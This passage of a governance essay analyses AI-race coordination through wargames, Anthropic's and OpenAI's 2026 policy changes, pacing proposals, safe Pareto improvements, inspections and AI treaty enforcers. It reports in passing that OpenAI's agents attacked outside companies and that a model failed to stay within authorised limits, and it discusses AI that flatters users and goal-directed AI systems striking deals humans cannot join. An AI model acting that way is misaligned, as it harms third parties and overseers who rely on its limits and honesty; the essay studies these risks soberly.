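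Governments usually brought about cooperation by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. International agreements had the best chance when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time and included strict verification. Deals drafted in the closing minutes tended to collapse. The facilitators also came to think that a good outcome depended on assuring both democratic and non-democratic governments that they would keep their autonomy. This fits the survival constraint, since a government that expects to lose its independence to the winner has little reason to hold back. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

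But the results depend heavily on the people who ran the games. The facilitators helped design Intelligence Rising, ruled on the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions, and they filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. We might expect such players to be unusually cautious, which makes it more surprising that none of them waited.

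On the other hand, the players had nothing to lose if an imaginary world ended, and the rules made cheating tempting. Teams could act in secret, and play stopped soon after the most advanced AI arrived, so cheaters didn't have to fear later retaliation. We can therefore learn little from the games about how often real agreements would fail, but the games are a good source of ways they might fail.

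### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause alone

Anthropic once promised the kind of restraint that no team in the games showed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its AI reached the next level of capability. The losses from such a pause would have fallen on Anthropic alone, and its competitors would have gained ground.

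Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

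This is the argument for staying ahead to do good, and it is more believable from a company that can say when it would hold back. Anthropic partly does this in an appendix. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match their precautions, delaying development until it can. If just one competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could feasibly copy, it will make a significant effort to copy it, but won't necessarily delay.

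Neither promise to delay applies when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that precautions are weakest. The promise to match everyone else is also hard to trigger. If Anthropic had four such competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of making a convincing case, all four would succeed only 41% of the time. Anthropic doesn't say how large a lead must be to count as significant, and it decides for itself whether it has one. No other company is a party to the policy. Anthropic can rewrite it at any time and had issued four further versions by 8 July.

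The need for short-term power explains the change well, since both the stated reason and the new promises depend on Anthropic's position relative to its rivals. Weak enforcement also played a part, since Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the leading developers. But a company that cared only about revenue would also have dropped a promise that might one day stop it from selling its products. Whether Anthropic delays the next time it has a clear lead would be better evidence of its motives than its written statements.

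### A letter that asked for brakes

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

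The statement was easy to support because governments would presumably pay for much of the work, and no company would lose ground until somebody used the tools. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI blogger thezvi, reproduces a rough count of who signed the letter, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI company DeepMind. SpaceXAI, Musk's company (also called xAI), was conspicuously missing. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, so we would expect more of its staff to sign even if they weren't trying to preserve their company's strong position.

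The employees who signed wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treated this as a textbook prisoner's dilemma, but the description fits a stag hunt equally well. Inspections could be enough in a stag hunt, while in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement would also need to punish violations. The signatories asked for "technical and governance tools", which could mean inspections alone or inspections backed by punishment.

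They also left the danger vague. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean AI models that break out of test environments, while some signatories meant machines that replace humanity. The blogger thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worth accepting to get more signatures. But the vague wording hides disagreements that would come out in a negotiation. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, signed because he thinks the world must slow down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball signed without knowing whether a slowdown will ever be necessary. If their employers disagreed as widely, they would value the same deal very differently.

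A more demanding request followed on 4 September, when a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all the leading AI companies to immediately set up a pacing framework that they would negotiate among themselves and third parties could verify. These negotiations would have forced the companies to discuss who had to slow down and by how much. The letter had no legal force. Its writers expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so they appealed to the companies.

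### Three steps, of which the first is cheap

Eight days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies in July. He did not want training to stop, and wrote that progress would "still seem fast". He thought an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

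His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. The second needs government support, because competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down.

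The evaluators will have desks, badges and company laptops at Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Anthropic accepted some risk to its trade secrets by letting them in before anyone had agreed to slow down. A company worried about the hold-up problem would have waited, so Anthropic's decision suggests that the risk is small, or that the company gets something in return, such as a reputation for safety. Within hours, Altman promised the same access. But evaluators can only check whether companies are keeping to a limit, and the companies had not yet agreed on one.

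Agreeing on one is harder because it would affect companies differently. Amodei wrote that pacing would not sacrifice companies' commercial advantage or "the United States' lead in AI". This reassures whoever is ahead, but to a company or country that is behind, it sounds like the freeze that A preferred in the choice between two treaties, when B wanted to catch up first.

Several of the complaints came from people in that position. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, who called the plan a "cartel by any other name". Satya Nadella, head of Microsoft, supported outside auditors but did not want a handful of entities in control. Hassabis called the plan the right path, said the details needed work, and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered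 the Hardest Test* reports that *The Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

Anthropic had given China some grounds for this suspicion. In an article about AI leadership in 2028, it warned that if the US didn't close loopholes in its controls on computing power, Chinese companies could catch up and authoritarian regimes would shape the rules for AI. Anthropic feared automated repression, which is a better reason for wanting to stay ahead than market share. But a Chinese negotiator would still conclude that the agreement must leave China behind.

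These complaints are the clearest sign in the 2026 record of a dispute over how to divide the gains from cooperation. They would be stronger evidence if the critics had offered to slow down on other terms, because someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated might also call the plan a cartel and reject every alternative.

### What the other company heads gave up

Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and added the next day that companies could start without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Musk gave up nothing by replying, and Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

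Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was less enthusiastic. In *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the news outlet ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models. On this view, companies don't need to coordinate because each can deal with its own dangerous products. He may be sincere, but the view also suits a company that wants to catch up, and Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have pulled ahead of everyone else.

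Others doubted that the people calling for a slowdown meant it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an investor who often criticises Amodei, argued that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it. He thought that demanding their preferred regulations first would look like blackmail. Before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that AI companies stressed security problems because they planned to sell security products.

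A slowdown that kept everyone in their current places would suit Anthropic, so its support is as consistent with self-interest as with fear. OpenAI's support is a little harder to explain by self-interest. If Karpf is right that Anthropic is winning, OpenAI would be agreeing to stay second, though it might accept that to hold off everyone else. On the day the essay came out, Altman also told *Fortune* that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public this year, given the concerns about AI safety. Delaying a share sale costs more than posting on social media, although a company can have several reasons to delay.

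Sacks has a point that the companies could do more without the government, and Altman partly concedes this in his second post. But if only one company stopped, the others could still build superintelligence, and a private agreement to stop might break the law. Sacks's argument is more useful as a way to test whether competitive pressure is all that keeps the companies from slowing down. Each company could publish the limit it would accept if all its rivals accepted the same one. This would commit it to nothing unless they agreed, so refusing would suggest that it had other reasons not to slow down.

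### The government that would have to enforce it

Amodei's second step depended on the US government, and President Trump rejected it almost immediately. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that Trump first said pacing would give China an advantage and blamed the worries about AI on "negative forces". On 14 September, Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Alberto reports that he also said "whoever wins AI wins".

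Trump gave two reasons, disbelief in the danger and fear of losing to China, and each strengthens the other. A president who thought the race had a 30% chance of ending in disaster would have to weigh that risk against the benefits of winning. If he thought the danger was invented, he would see only the benefits, and a deal with China would seem like a concession for nothing. Trump's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how he would act if he feared AI.

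Grech also notes that by 17 September neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea again. Three days of silence is weak evidence, but it suggests that they found it easier to agree with Amodei than to disagree with the president.

On 29 September, two weeks after Trump's outburst, he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies have to pay for audits, but these measures don't require any of them to slow down or give up its place. Meta and Nvidia joined despite Zuckerberg's and Huang's doubts, so signing is weak evidence of belief in the danger. The accord mostly confirms that powerful actors agree easily when nobody's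 position is at stake. On the day he signed it, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

The two governments had also agreed to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, with the next exchange due by November. Reuters reported that the Chinese statement described the talks simply as a dialogue on AI. An incident channel does not limit what either country builds, but it can benefit both even if each intends to win, because neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack.

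Fearon would take hard bargaining over terms as a sign that the United States and China expected a deal to be enforceable, but they have not yet begun such bargaining. So a dispute over which AI systems each country may train cannot yet have stopped them from reaching a deal.

### Whether OpenAI could afford to stop

Meanwhile, OpenAI slowed down twice on its own. After the July attacks, it paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that it uses to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. It says it restarted that run on 28 August, but The Indian Express described the run as reportedly still on hold after Amodei's essay came out. In September, after further incidents involving its agents, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing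 and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a report, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

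OpenAI bore the burden of all this, and any rival that kept going gained an advantage. No agreement required OpenAI to stop or prevents it from starting again.

A two-week pause is a small test of how long a leader can stop without falling too far behind. If B grows 50% a year and the cut-off is half its strength, as in the earlier example, an actor that started level and stopped growing for two weeks would still have 98% of B's strength. It could stop for about 20 months before it reached the cut-off. If B doubled its strength every four months instead, two weeks would leave the actor with 92%, and it would reach the cut-off after four months. So the August pause suggests that a leading company can survive a delay of weeks, but it isn't evidence about a delay of a year, the shortest that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk.

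The pauses may also have required little sacrifice. A company whose agents attack outsiders risks lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers, so it has its own reasons to stop and fix the problem, whatever its rivals do. Carmakers recall faulty cars for similar reasons. The blogger who reproduced the employees' statement thinks the labs are "massively underinvesting" in safety even for their own interests, and that investing more would help them sell their products. If so, companies might take many precautions without any agreement, but would still race where the danger fell mainly on other people.

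Shelving a release costs revenue, but a company can still keep its lead because it can use the unreleased model in its own research. A pause in training puts that lead at greater risk. It also differs from the behaviour of the players in Intelligence Rising, who never waited, even when asked directly. They had no customers or courts to answer to and had never experienced an accident of their own. Axios reports that Altman, by contrast, described the July attack as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". An accident may convince an AI company's leader of the danger faster than years of warnings, including his own.

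The September pause could become a better test of slack, because OpenAI tied its end to better safeguards rather than a date. If the pause lasted for months while Anthropic and Google kept training, and OpenAI kept its investors and best engineers, other companies would find it harder to argue that they cannot wait. If OpenAI resumed as soon as a rival pulled ahead, before finishing the safeguards, that would be good evidence for the survival constraint.

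## Arrangements that could make an agreement possible

OpenAI paused without asking anything of its rivals. A lasting agreement would have to give each party an acceptable share of the gains, survive shifts in power, and keep them safe while they hold back. No single arrangement does all three, and some that help with one problem make another worse.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

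In the choice between two treaties, A wanted a freeze because it was ahead, and B wanted to catch up first. Suppose they negotiate earlier, when each has an even chance of ending up ahead. A freeze gives the leader 6 and the other party 2, so each expects 4 from it. Each also expects 4 from the treaty that allows catching up, so neither has a reason to hold out for one treaty over the other.

The dispute returns as the parties learn who is likely to lead. If both think A has an 80% chance of being ahead, A expects 5.2 from a freeze and 2.8 from the other treaty, and B expects the reverse. Overconfidence can remove the dispute, because both prefer the freeze if each gives itself an 80% chance. But one of them will turn out not to be ahead, and it will then want to leave the treaty.

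The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that today's developers may be better placed to settle such questions than the far-sighted AI systems that come after them. It quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who wrote in 1989 that negotiators who don't know where the Pareto frontier lies have to explore it together, while those who do know immediately start using tactics to get the point on it that suits them best. Negotiators who have to explore may miss a better deal, but they are less likely to reach a stalemate.

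This approach may come too late for a freeze on AI companies, since everyone can see roughly who is ahead. It could still work for things that nobody has yet, such as factories run entirely by AI or claims to resources in space.

### Stakes in a rival's success

Parties that already know who is ahead could still agree to share the prize, so that the loser gets more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a team whose enmity is 1 gets nothing if its rival wins. Suppose two companies exchange shares, so that the winner keeps two thirds of the prize and the loser gets a third. Enmity then falls to 0.5, because losing is worth half as much as winning. If both teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster in the model falls from 67% to 42%.

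Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company would promise to share with the public part of any profits so large that they made up a substantial share of the world's output. The promise costs little today because the company would pay only if it earned such profits, which is unlikely.

In the racing model, however, a winner that gave a third of its prize to the public would still leave its rival with nothing, so enmity would stay at 1 and neither team would take more care. The clause would do more to reassure governments and citizens who feared being left out, but they may fear losing control as much as losing money.

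OpenAI once limited its investors' earnings, capping Microsoft's share of future profits at 100 times its initial investment, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. In late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion, on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company without such caps. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and its nonprofit foundation now owns about a quarter of the business.

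That quarter could be worth a great deal even if profits stay ordinary. But the old caps mattered most if profits became enormous, the case the Windfall Clause is meant for. OpenAI gave up the caps when it needed investors' money, so a short-term need for power can lead a company to abandon its promise to share future gains.

A company could also promise to help a rival that is ahead. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) before OpenAI did. The typical trigger it gave was a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

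Such a promise could make the leader more careful. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.1 above the second team's and 0.4 above the third's, and enmity is 1. The leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.1 while the second team is racing, but this can rise to 0.4 if the second team joins the leader.

But the second team gives up its place, and the Charter's clause doesn't specify what that team would get in return. OpenAI would also have judged for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI. By 2026 several companies could each have claimed to be the project the others should assist.

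The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside for a competitor (Euronews, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, Altman still thinks OpenAI may at times have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. This leaves room for cooperation but is much weaker than a promise to stop competing, and OpenAI reserves the right to change course under another of the principles.

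### A simple rule or a neutral arbiter

The parties might adopt a rule because it stands out, as equal division does. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) accept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* that some games have one obvious solution, but think many do not. If two rules stand out and favour different parties, choosing between them is another dispute over shares.

A limit that applies equally to every company can still favor some of them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed shared safety standards and spoke of limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A common ceiling on capability would let other companies catch up once the leader reached it, whereas a freeze would keep the leader ahead. The leader might therefore accept only a very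 high ceiling, which would do little to reduce the danger before anyone reached it.

An arbiter could choose the split instead. Each side would submit a final offer, and the arbiter would have to pick one of them unchanged. A party that asks for too much makes its rival's offer more likely to win, so both have a reason to be moderate. Major League Baseball settles some salary disputes this way.

Arbitration fails if the loser ignores the decision. In 1977 an international tribunal awarded Chile three disputed islands in the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. Argentina rejected the award and came close to war with Chile the next year. The two countries signed a treaty in 1984 only after the Vatican mediated, and it still left the islands with Chile. An arbiter for AI would have to understand the technology and have no stake in who led it, and it is hard to think of a government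 or company that would qualify.

### Making a breakdown less harmful

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that parties who can't agree on a split could still agree to make their disagreement less harmful. In their example, two countries want the same desert because geologists have found oil there. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or give way. Each country also raises an army by default, because an armed country could invade an unarmed one. If both commissions demand the desert, the countries go to war.

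Under the proposed arrangement, neither country raises an army. Each also instructs its commission to treat conflicting demands as if they would still lead to war, perhaps by cutting the commission's pay as much as it would have after a war. Each gives these instructions only if the other does. The table shows what the countries themselves get.

| What the commissions do | By default | Under the arrangement |
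|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The odd instruction is meant to keep the negotiation the same. Without it, both commissions would always demand the desert, knowing that a clash was now harmless, and each country would get 1. A country that had expected its rival to give way, and so hoped for 2, would refuse to take part. With the instruction, the commissions face the same incentives as before and should make the same choices. Whichever country would have got the desert still gets it, and the only difference is that a war in which each side would lose 3 becomes a harmless result worth 1 to each.

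If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, they clash one time in sixteen, and the arrangement raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries can accept the arrangement without agreeing on these probabilities, because it leaves neither worse off whatever the commissions do. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a *safe Pareto improvement*.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two such arrangements for AI systems. In one, systems that fail to agree accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the other, a developer gives its system a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that the system cares about slightly more than its original goal. Anyone who wants to threaten the system will then target the surrogate goal instead of the original one.

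Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add a payment to an outsider. In their game of Chicken, two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, each loses 9, and any other result is worth 6 to the pair. The players could write their choices on paper and then act safely whatever they wrote. If both wrote "dare", they would pay an outsider 24, so each would still end up losing 9. They sell the right to this payment in advance. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the right is worth about 0.67, and selling it at that price raises the pair's expected total from 5.33 to 6. Two companies might be able to do this, but two nuclear powers would have to convince a buyer that they would pay a sum as damaging to them as a war.

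The main danger is that the parties demand more once a breakdown harms them less. Suppose the first country uses the arrangement as cover to appoint a commission that always demands the desert. If the second country's commission still demands it only a quarter of the time, the second country's expected payoff is only 0.25, less than it expected by default. So a party should take part only if it can check that its rival hasn't started demanding more.

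Other countries can see an army, but they can't easily check what a government has privately told its negotiators to value. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rest on promises others can verify afterwards. This approach suits disarmament better than it suits secret instructions.

The parties may also want different improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of improvement on large numbers of randomly generated games. Letting players pay each other made improvements available more often but also tended to make the choice between improvements more contentious, because money can move gains from one player to the other.

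The guaranteed benefit is also modest. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers players represented by computer programs that can read each other's code. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each prefers renegotiating to accepting a breakdown. Each then gets at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, but the paper proves that renegotiation guarantees nothing more. In the desert example, that minimum is 0 instead of −3, so the weaker side would avoid a war but might get none of the oil.

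### Inspections that are fast enough

Making disagreement less harmful doesn't help a party that expects its rival to break the agreement. Inspectors can reduce this fear, but how good they need to be depends on how fast a cheater can pull ahead. If the honest party grows 20% a year and the cheater 50%, as in the earlier example, the honest party takes just over three years to fall to half the cheater's strength. If the cheater instead doubles its strength every four months, the same fall takes less than four and a half months.

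Suppose inspectors visit every month, and each visit has a 30% chance of uncovering a hidden project. They would almost certainly find it within three years, but there is a 24% chance that they would miss it in the first four visits. To bring that below 1%, each visit would need a nearly 70% chance of finding the project, and the honest party would still need time to respond.

AI companies have started to let inspectors in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside groups that will assess its models' alignment and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees and a way to handle disputes. This is useful practice for checking a treaty, but the groups are assessing OpenAI's own safety work rather than whether it keeps to a limit shared with rivals.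 A rival that relied on their findings would probably also want a say in choosing the inspectors.

### Steps small enough to survive

A party that can't rule out betrayal can limit how much it would lose from a single betrayal. Suppose two equally strong companies agree to pause for a year, but one secretly continues and doubles its strength every four months. The honest company ends the year with an eighth of its rival's strength. If they instead pause for two weeks at a time, and renew the pause only after inspectors confirm that both have stopped, a betrayed company still has 92% of its rival's strength when it finds out. If inspectors need four months to detect a breach, however, two-week pauses are no safer than four-month ones.

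A deal divided into small steps can still fail if everyone knows which step is last. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint gave each party 4, and cheating a partner who showed restraint gave 5. Suppose they divide the deal into ten equal steps. At the tenth, there is no later cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Because they expect this, they have no reason to show restraint at the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so they cheat from the first.

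They can avoid this by making each step slightly smaller than the one before and never scheduling a last step. If each step is nine tenths as large as the previous one, the first covers a tenth of the whole deal. Cheating at the first step gains a party 0.5, while continuing gains it 0.4 immediately and, if the parties are patient, another 3.6 later. At every later step, the amounts are smaller but in the same proportion. If one party cheats at the first step, the other loses only 0.1.

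This works for things that parties can give up gradually, such as chips or months of training, but it works badly for a discovery that would give one party a decisive lead all at once, because the party can't hand over the discovery in parts.

### Guarantees for those who fall behind

In an earlier example, a patient actor raced because restraint gave it only a 70% chance each year of keeping its place, while racing gave it 95%. With a discount factor of 0.95, a guarantee that raised the 70% to 85% would be enough to make restraint slightly better than racing. The chance doesn't have to reach 95%, because the actor also gains more each year from restraint.

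For a company, the guarantee could be a fund that keeps it solvent during a pause, or access to the leader's models. The fund would need a closed list of members, since otherwise it would attract new companies that wanted to be paid for pausing. For a state, the guarantee could be a defensive alliance, or AI models trained to refuse to help overthrow another government.

*Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on AI and rivalry between great powers, argues that advanced AI could also create opportunities for unprecedented security, and that the main obstacles are institutional inertia and expectations states have formed over thousands of years of conflict. If AI made defence much easier, a state could fall further behind its rivals before it was in danger, so it would need weaker guarantees to accept an agreement.

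The party giving the guarantee will be strongest when the other most needs the guarantee, which is another commitment problem. Recipients would be safer with assets they received now, such as chips on their own territory or shares that a third country kept for them. But chips that could protect a laggard could also help it overtake the leader, so the leader will want to hand over as few as possible.

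### AI as an adviser

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects that a small number of leaders with truthful AI advisers would find it easy to coordinate. Good forecasts would help most against overconfidence. If advisers gave the overconfident A and B the same accurate estimate of who would win, their combined demands would no longer exceed what there was to share, though they would still have to agree on a split.

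Greenblatt's hope that AI will keep some of its owners in power even without coordination also depends on the AI being loyal and competent.

Davidson's objection to his own view is that truthful advice may be hard to find. Companies might earn more from AI that flatters its users, and governments might prefer AI that justifies what they are already doing. Most people would then treat accurate warnings as attacks. He doubts this problem would become very serious, because AI has to be accurate about anything people can check, and companies could still use truthful models internally.

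People may also fail to act on advice they believe. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that companies keep growing more bureaucratic even though everyone has seen it happen many times. He thinks AI will both improve our ability to coordinate and strengthen the pressures that work against human interests, and that it is unclear which effect will dominate. Accurate advice could even start a conflict, for example if a government attacks because its adviser correctly forecast that a rival was about to overtake it.

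### AI as the enforcer of a treaty

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, has suggested that rivals could jointly inspect an AI system and then rely on it to enforce an agreement between them. Such a system might make their promises binding, which advice can't do. Wiblin and Duvenaud have discussed his idea.

*Freeing Thucydides*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar proposal. Rival states have never had an institution they would trust with enough force to punish whoever breaks a promise. An AI system that controlled weapons might come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely. To build trust in it, rivals could train the system together or share custody of its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

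The enforcer wouldn't have to be perfectly reliable. In the earlier example of a rising and a declining party, a permanent share of 0.66 would have been worth 6.6 to the declining party, against 5.6 from fighting. Suppose the enforcer might fail after the first year. If it did, the rising party would bargain as hard as it could, and the declining party would get only 2.1 in total. The declining party should still accept the agreement if it thinks the enforcer has at least a 78% chance of working.

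Davidson points out that inspection has a circular problem. A's AI would have to examine B's training data and code to confirm that B's AI would keep a promise. B would fear that A's AI might leak those secrets, so B would want to verify A's AI first, and A would have the same fear about B's AI. Training a new system together avoids some of this problem, but *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that one side could still subtly sabotage the system.

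A permanent enforcer would also make bargaining harder. In Fearon's model of holding out, a state that discounts the future by 2% a year values better terms at 50 times their annual benefit if they last forever, and the average wait for agreement can be as long as five years. If the terms lasted only ten years, they would be worth about 9 times their annual benefit, and the longest average wait would fall to about 11 months. The parties would have to negotiate again later, but they would be much more likely to have a treaty in the meantime. Permanence would also give each party a reason to build up its strength quickly before signing, because its strength on that day could determine its share forever.

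Another objection is the speed of change. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that faster change worsens commitment problems, but adds that higher stakes put more pressure on the parties to negotiate. One reader replied that nobody would tolerate the risk of losing and that the situation would end "in fire". The outcome may depend on whether someone can build an enforcer that all sides trust before one of them gains a decisive lead, and the post allows that the lead could come first.

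Stronger parties would probably have better AI too. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said she expects the rich to have much more computing power and to turn their money into AI labour more efficiently than others. In the bargaining example, A risked a contest because it didn't know how much B stood to lose. With an excellent AI adviser, A could learn exactly how little B would accept. A and B would then be more likely to agree, but B would gain almost nothing.

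AI systems may also be better than people at using these tools. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that advanced systems might check each other's decision procedures, for example by reading source code. People can't be checked this way, so AI systems with their own goals could make binding deals with each other that humans couldn't join or match.

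The same transparency can make threats more credible. Suppose two systems each build a successor that must demand 60% of some resource, and neither sees what the other has done until it is too late. The two demands can't both be met. Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that developers could make their systems compatible in advance or build a single system together. A single system would remove the need for AIs to bargain with each other, but the developers would still have to agree on its goals and how to divide its ownership.

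### A deal at everyone else's expense

An enforcer would serve whoever wrote the treaty. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if AI systems are loyal to political leaders instead of to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could take everything from everyone else and make the result permanent.

Bargaining theory offers little protection against this, because it counts only gains to the parties. Suppose a race would leave A and B worse off by 20 in total, and outsiders own 60 that A and B could take only by acting together. A deal that only ends the race gives A and B a surplus of 20, while a deal that also takes the outsiders' 60 gives them 80. The second surplus can be split in a wider range of ways that both prefer to racing. A and B would call either deal a Pareto improvement, even though the second harms the outsiders.

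Hadshar explains why outsiders might not be able to resist. Anyone who wants to launch a coup or run a huge company now needs many other people to cooperate, but wouldn't if AI could do all the work. She imagines AI-powered organisations making strategic deals, in which each gives the others something they want in return for the freedom to pursue its own plans.

In one of Hadshar's scenarios, elections continue, but parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to choose candidates, and voters without jobs elect whoever offers the best handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Hadshar thinks this future would be much worse than one with proper representation, even if everyone were well off. She also worries that people might starve, since rich countries already let people in poor ones starve when preventing it would cost them very little.

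Some AI companies promise to share access instead of control. The Decoder observes that Altman presents a choice between a few companies having power over superintelligence and people in general having it, and that giving everyone access would let OpenAI remain a central provider. A person with a very capable assistant may be much better off, but the company still decides what the assistant will refuse to do. Duvenaud expects governments to be reluctant to let citizens use AI that could organise effective opposition to them.

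People who believe that an AI race could kill them may prefer an agreement among oligarchs to no agreement, even if the terms are bad for them. The oligarchs can then use that preference to dismiss demands for better terms.

Including more parties in the negotiations would make a deal fairer but could also make it harder to reach. If each party independently had a 90% chance of accepting a draft, two parties would both accept it 81% of the time, but ten would all accept it only 35% of the time. Letting a majority decide would remove the need for everyone to agree, but the majority could then take everything from the rest.

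On the other hand, wider participation brings in people who would suffer most from a contest. In the basic example, both sides would accept any share for A from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose the citizens on each side would also lose 0.2 in a contest, which their leaders had ignored. If the negotiators had to count those losses, the range would widen to between 0.3 and 0.9.

One compromise is for a few parties to negotiate the limits on AI while everyone else has rights that the negotiators can't trade away, such as a minimum share of the gains and a vote on the final treaty. A and B could no longer take the outsiders' 60, but they would still save 20 by ending the race, which was their original reason to agree. These rights would have to last after people's work stopped giving them leverage. If an AI system enforced the treaty, citizens would need their own inspectors, because A and B could quietly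 agree to remove any protection that only they could check.
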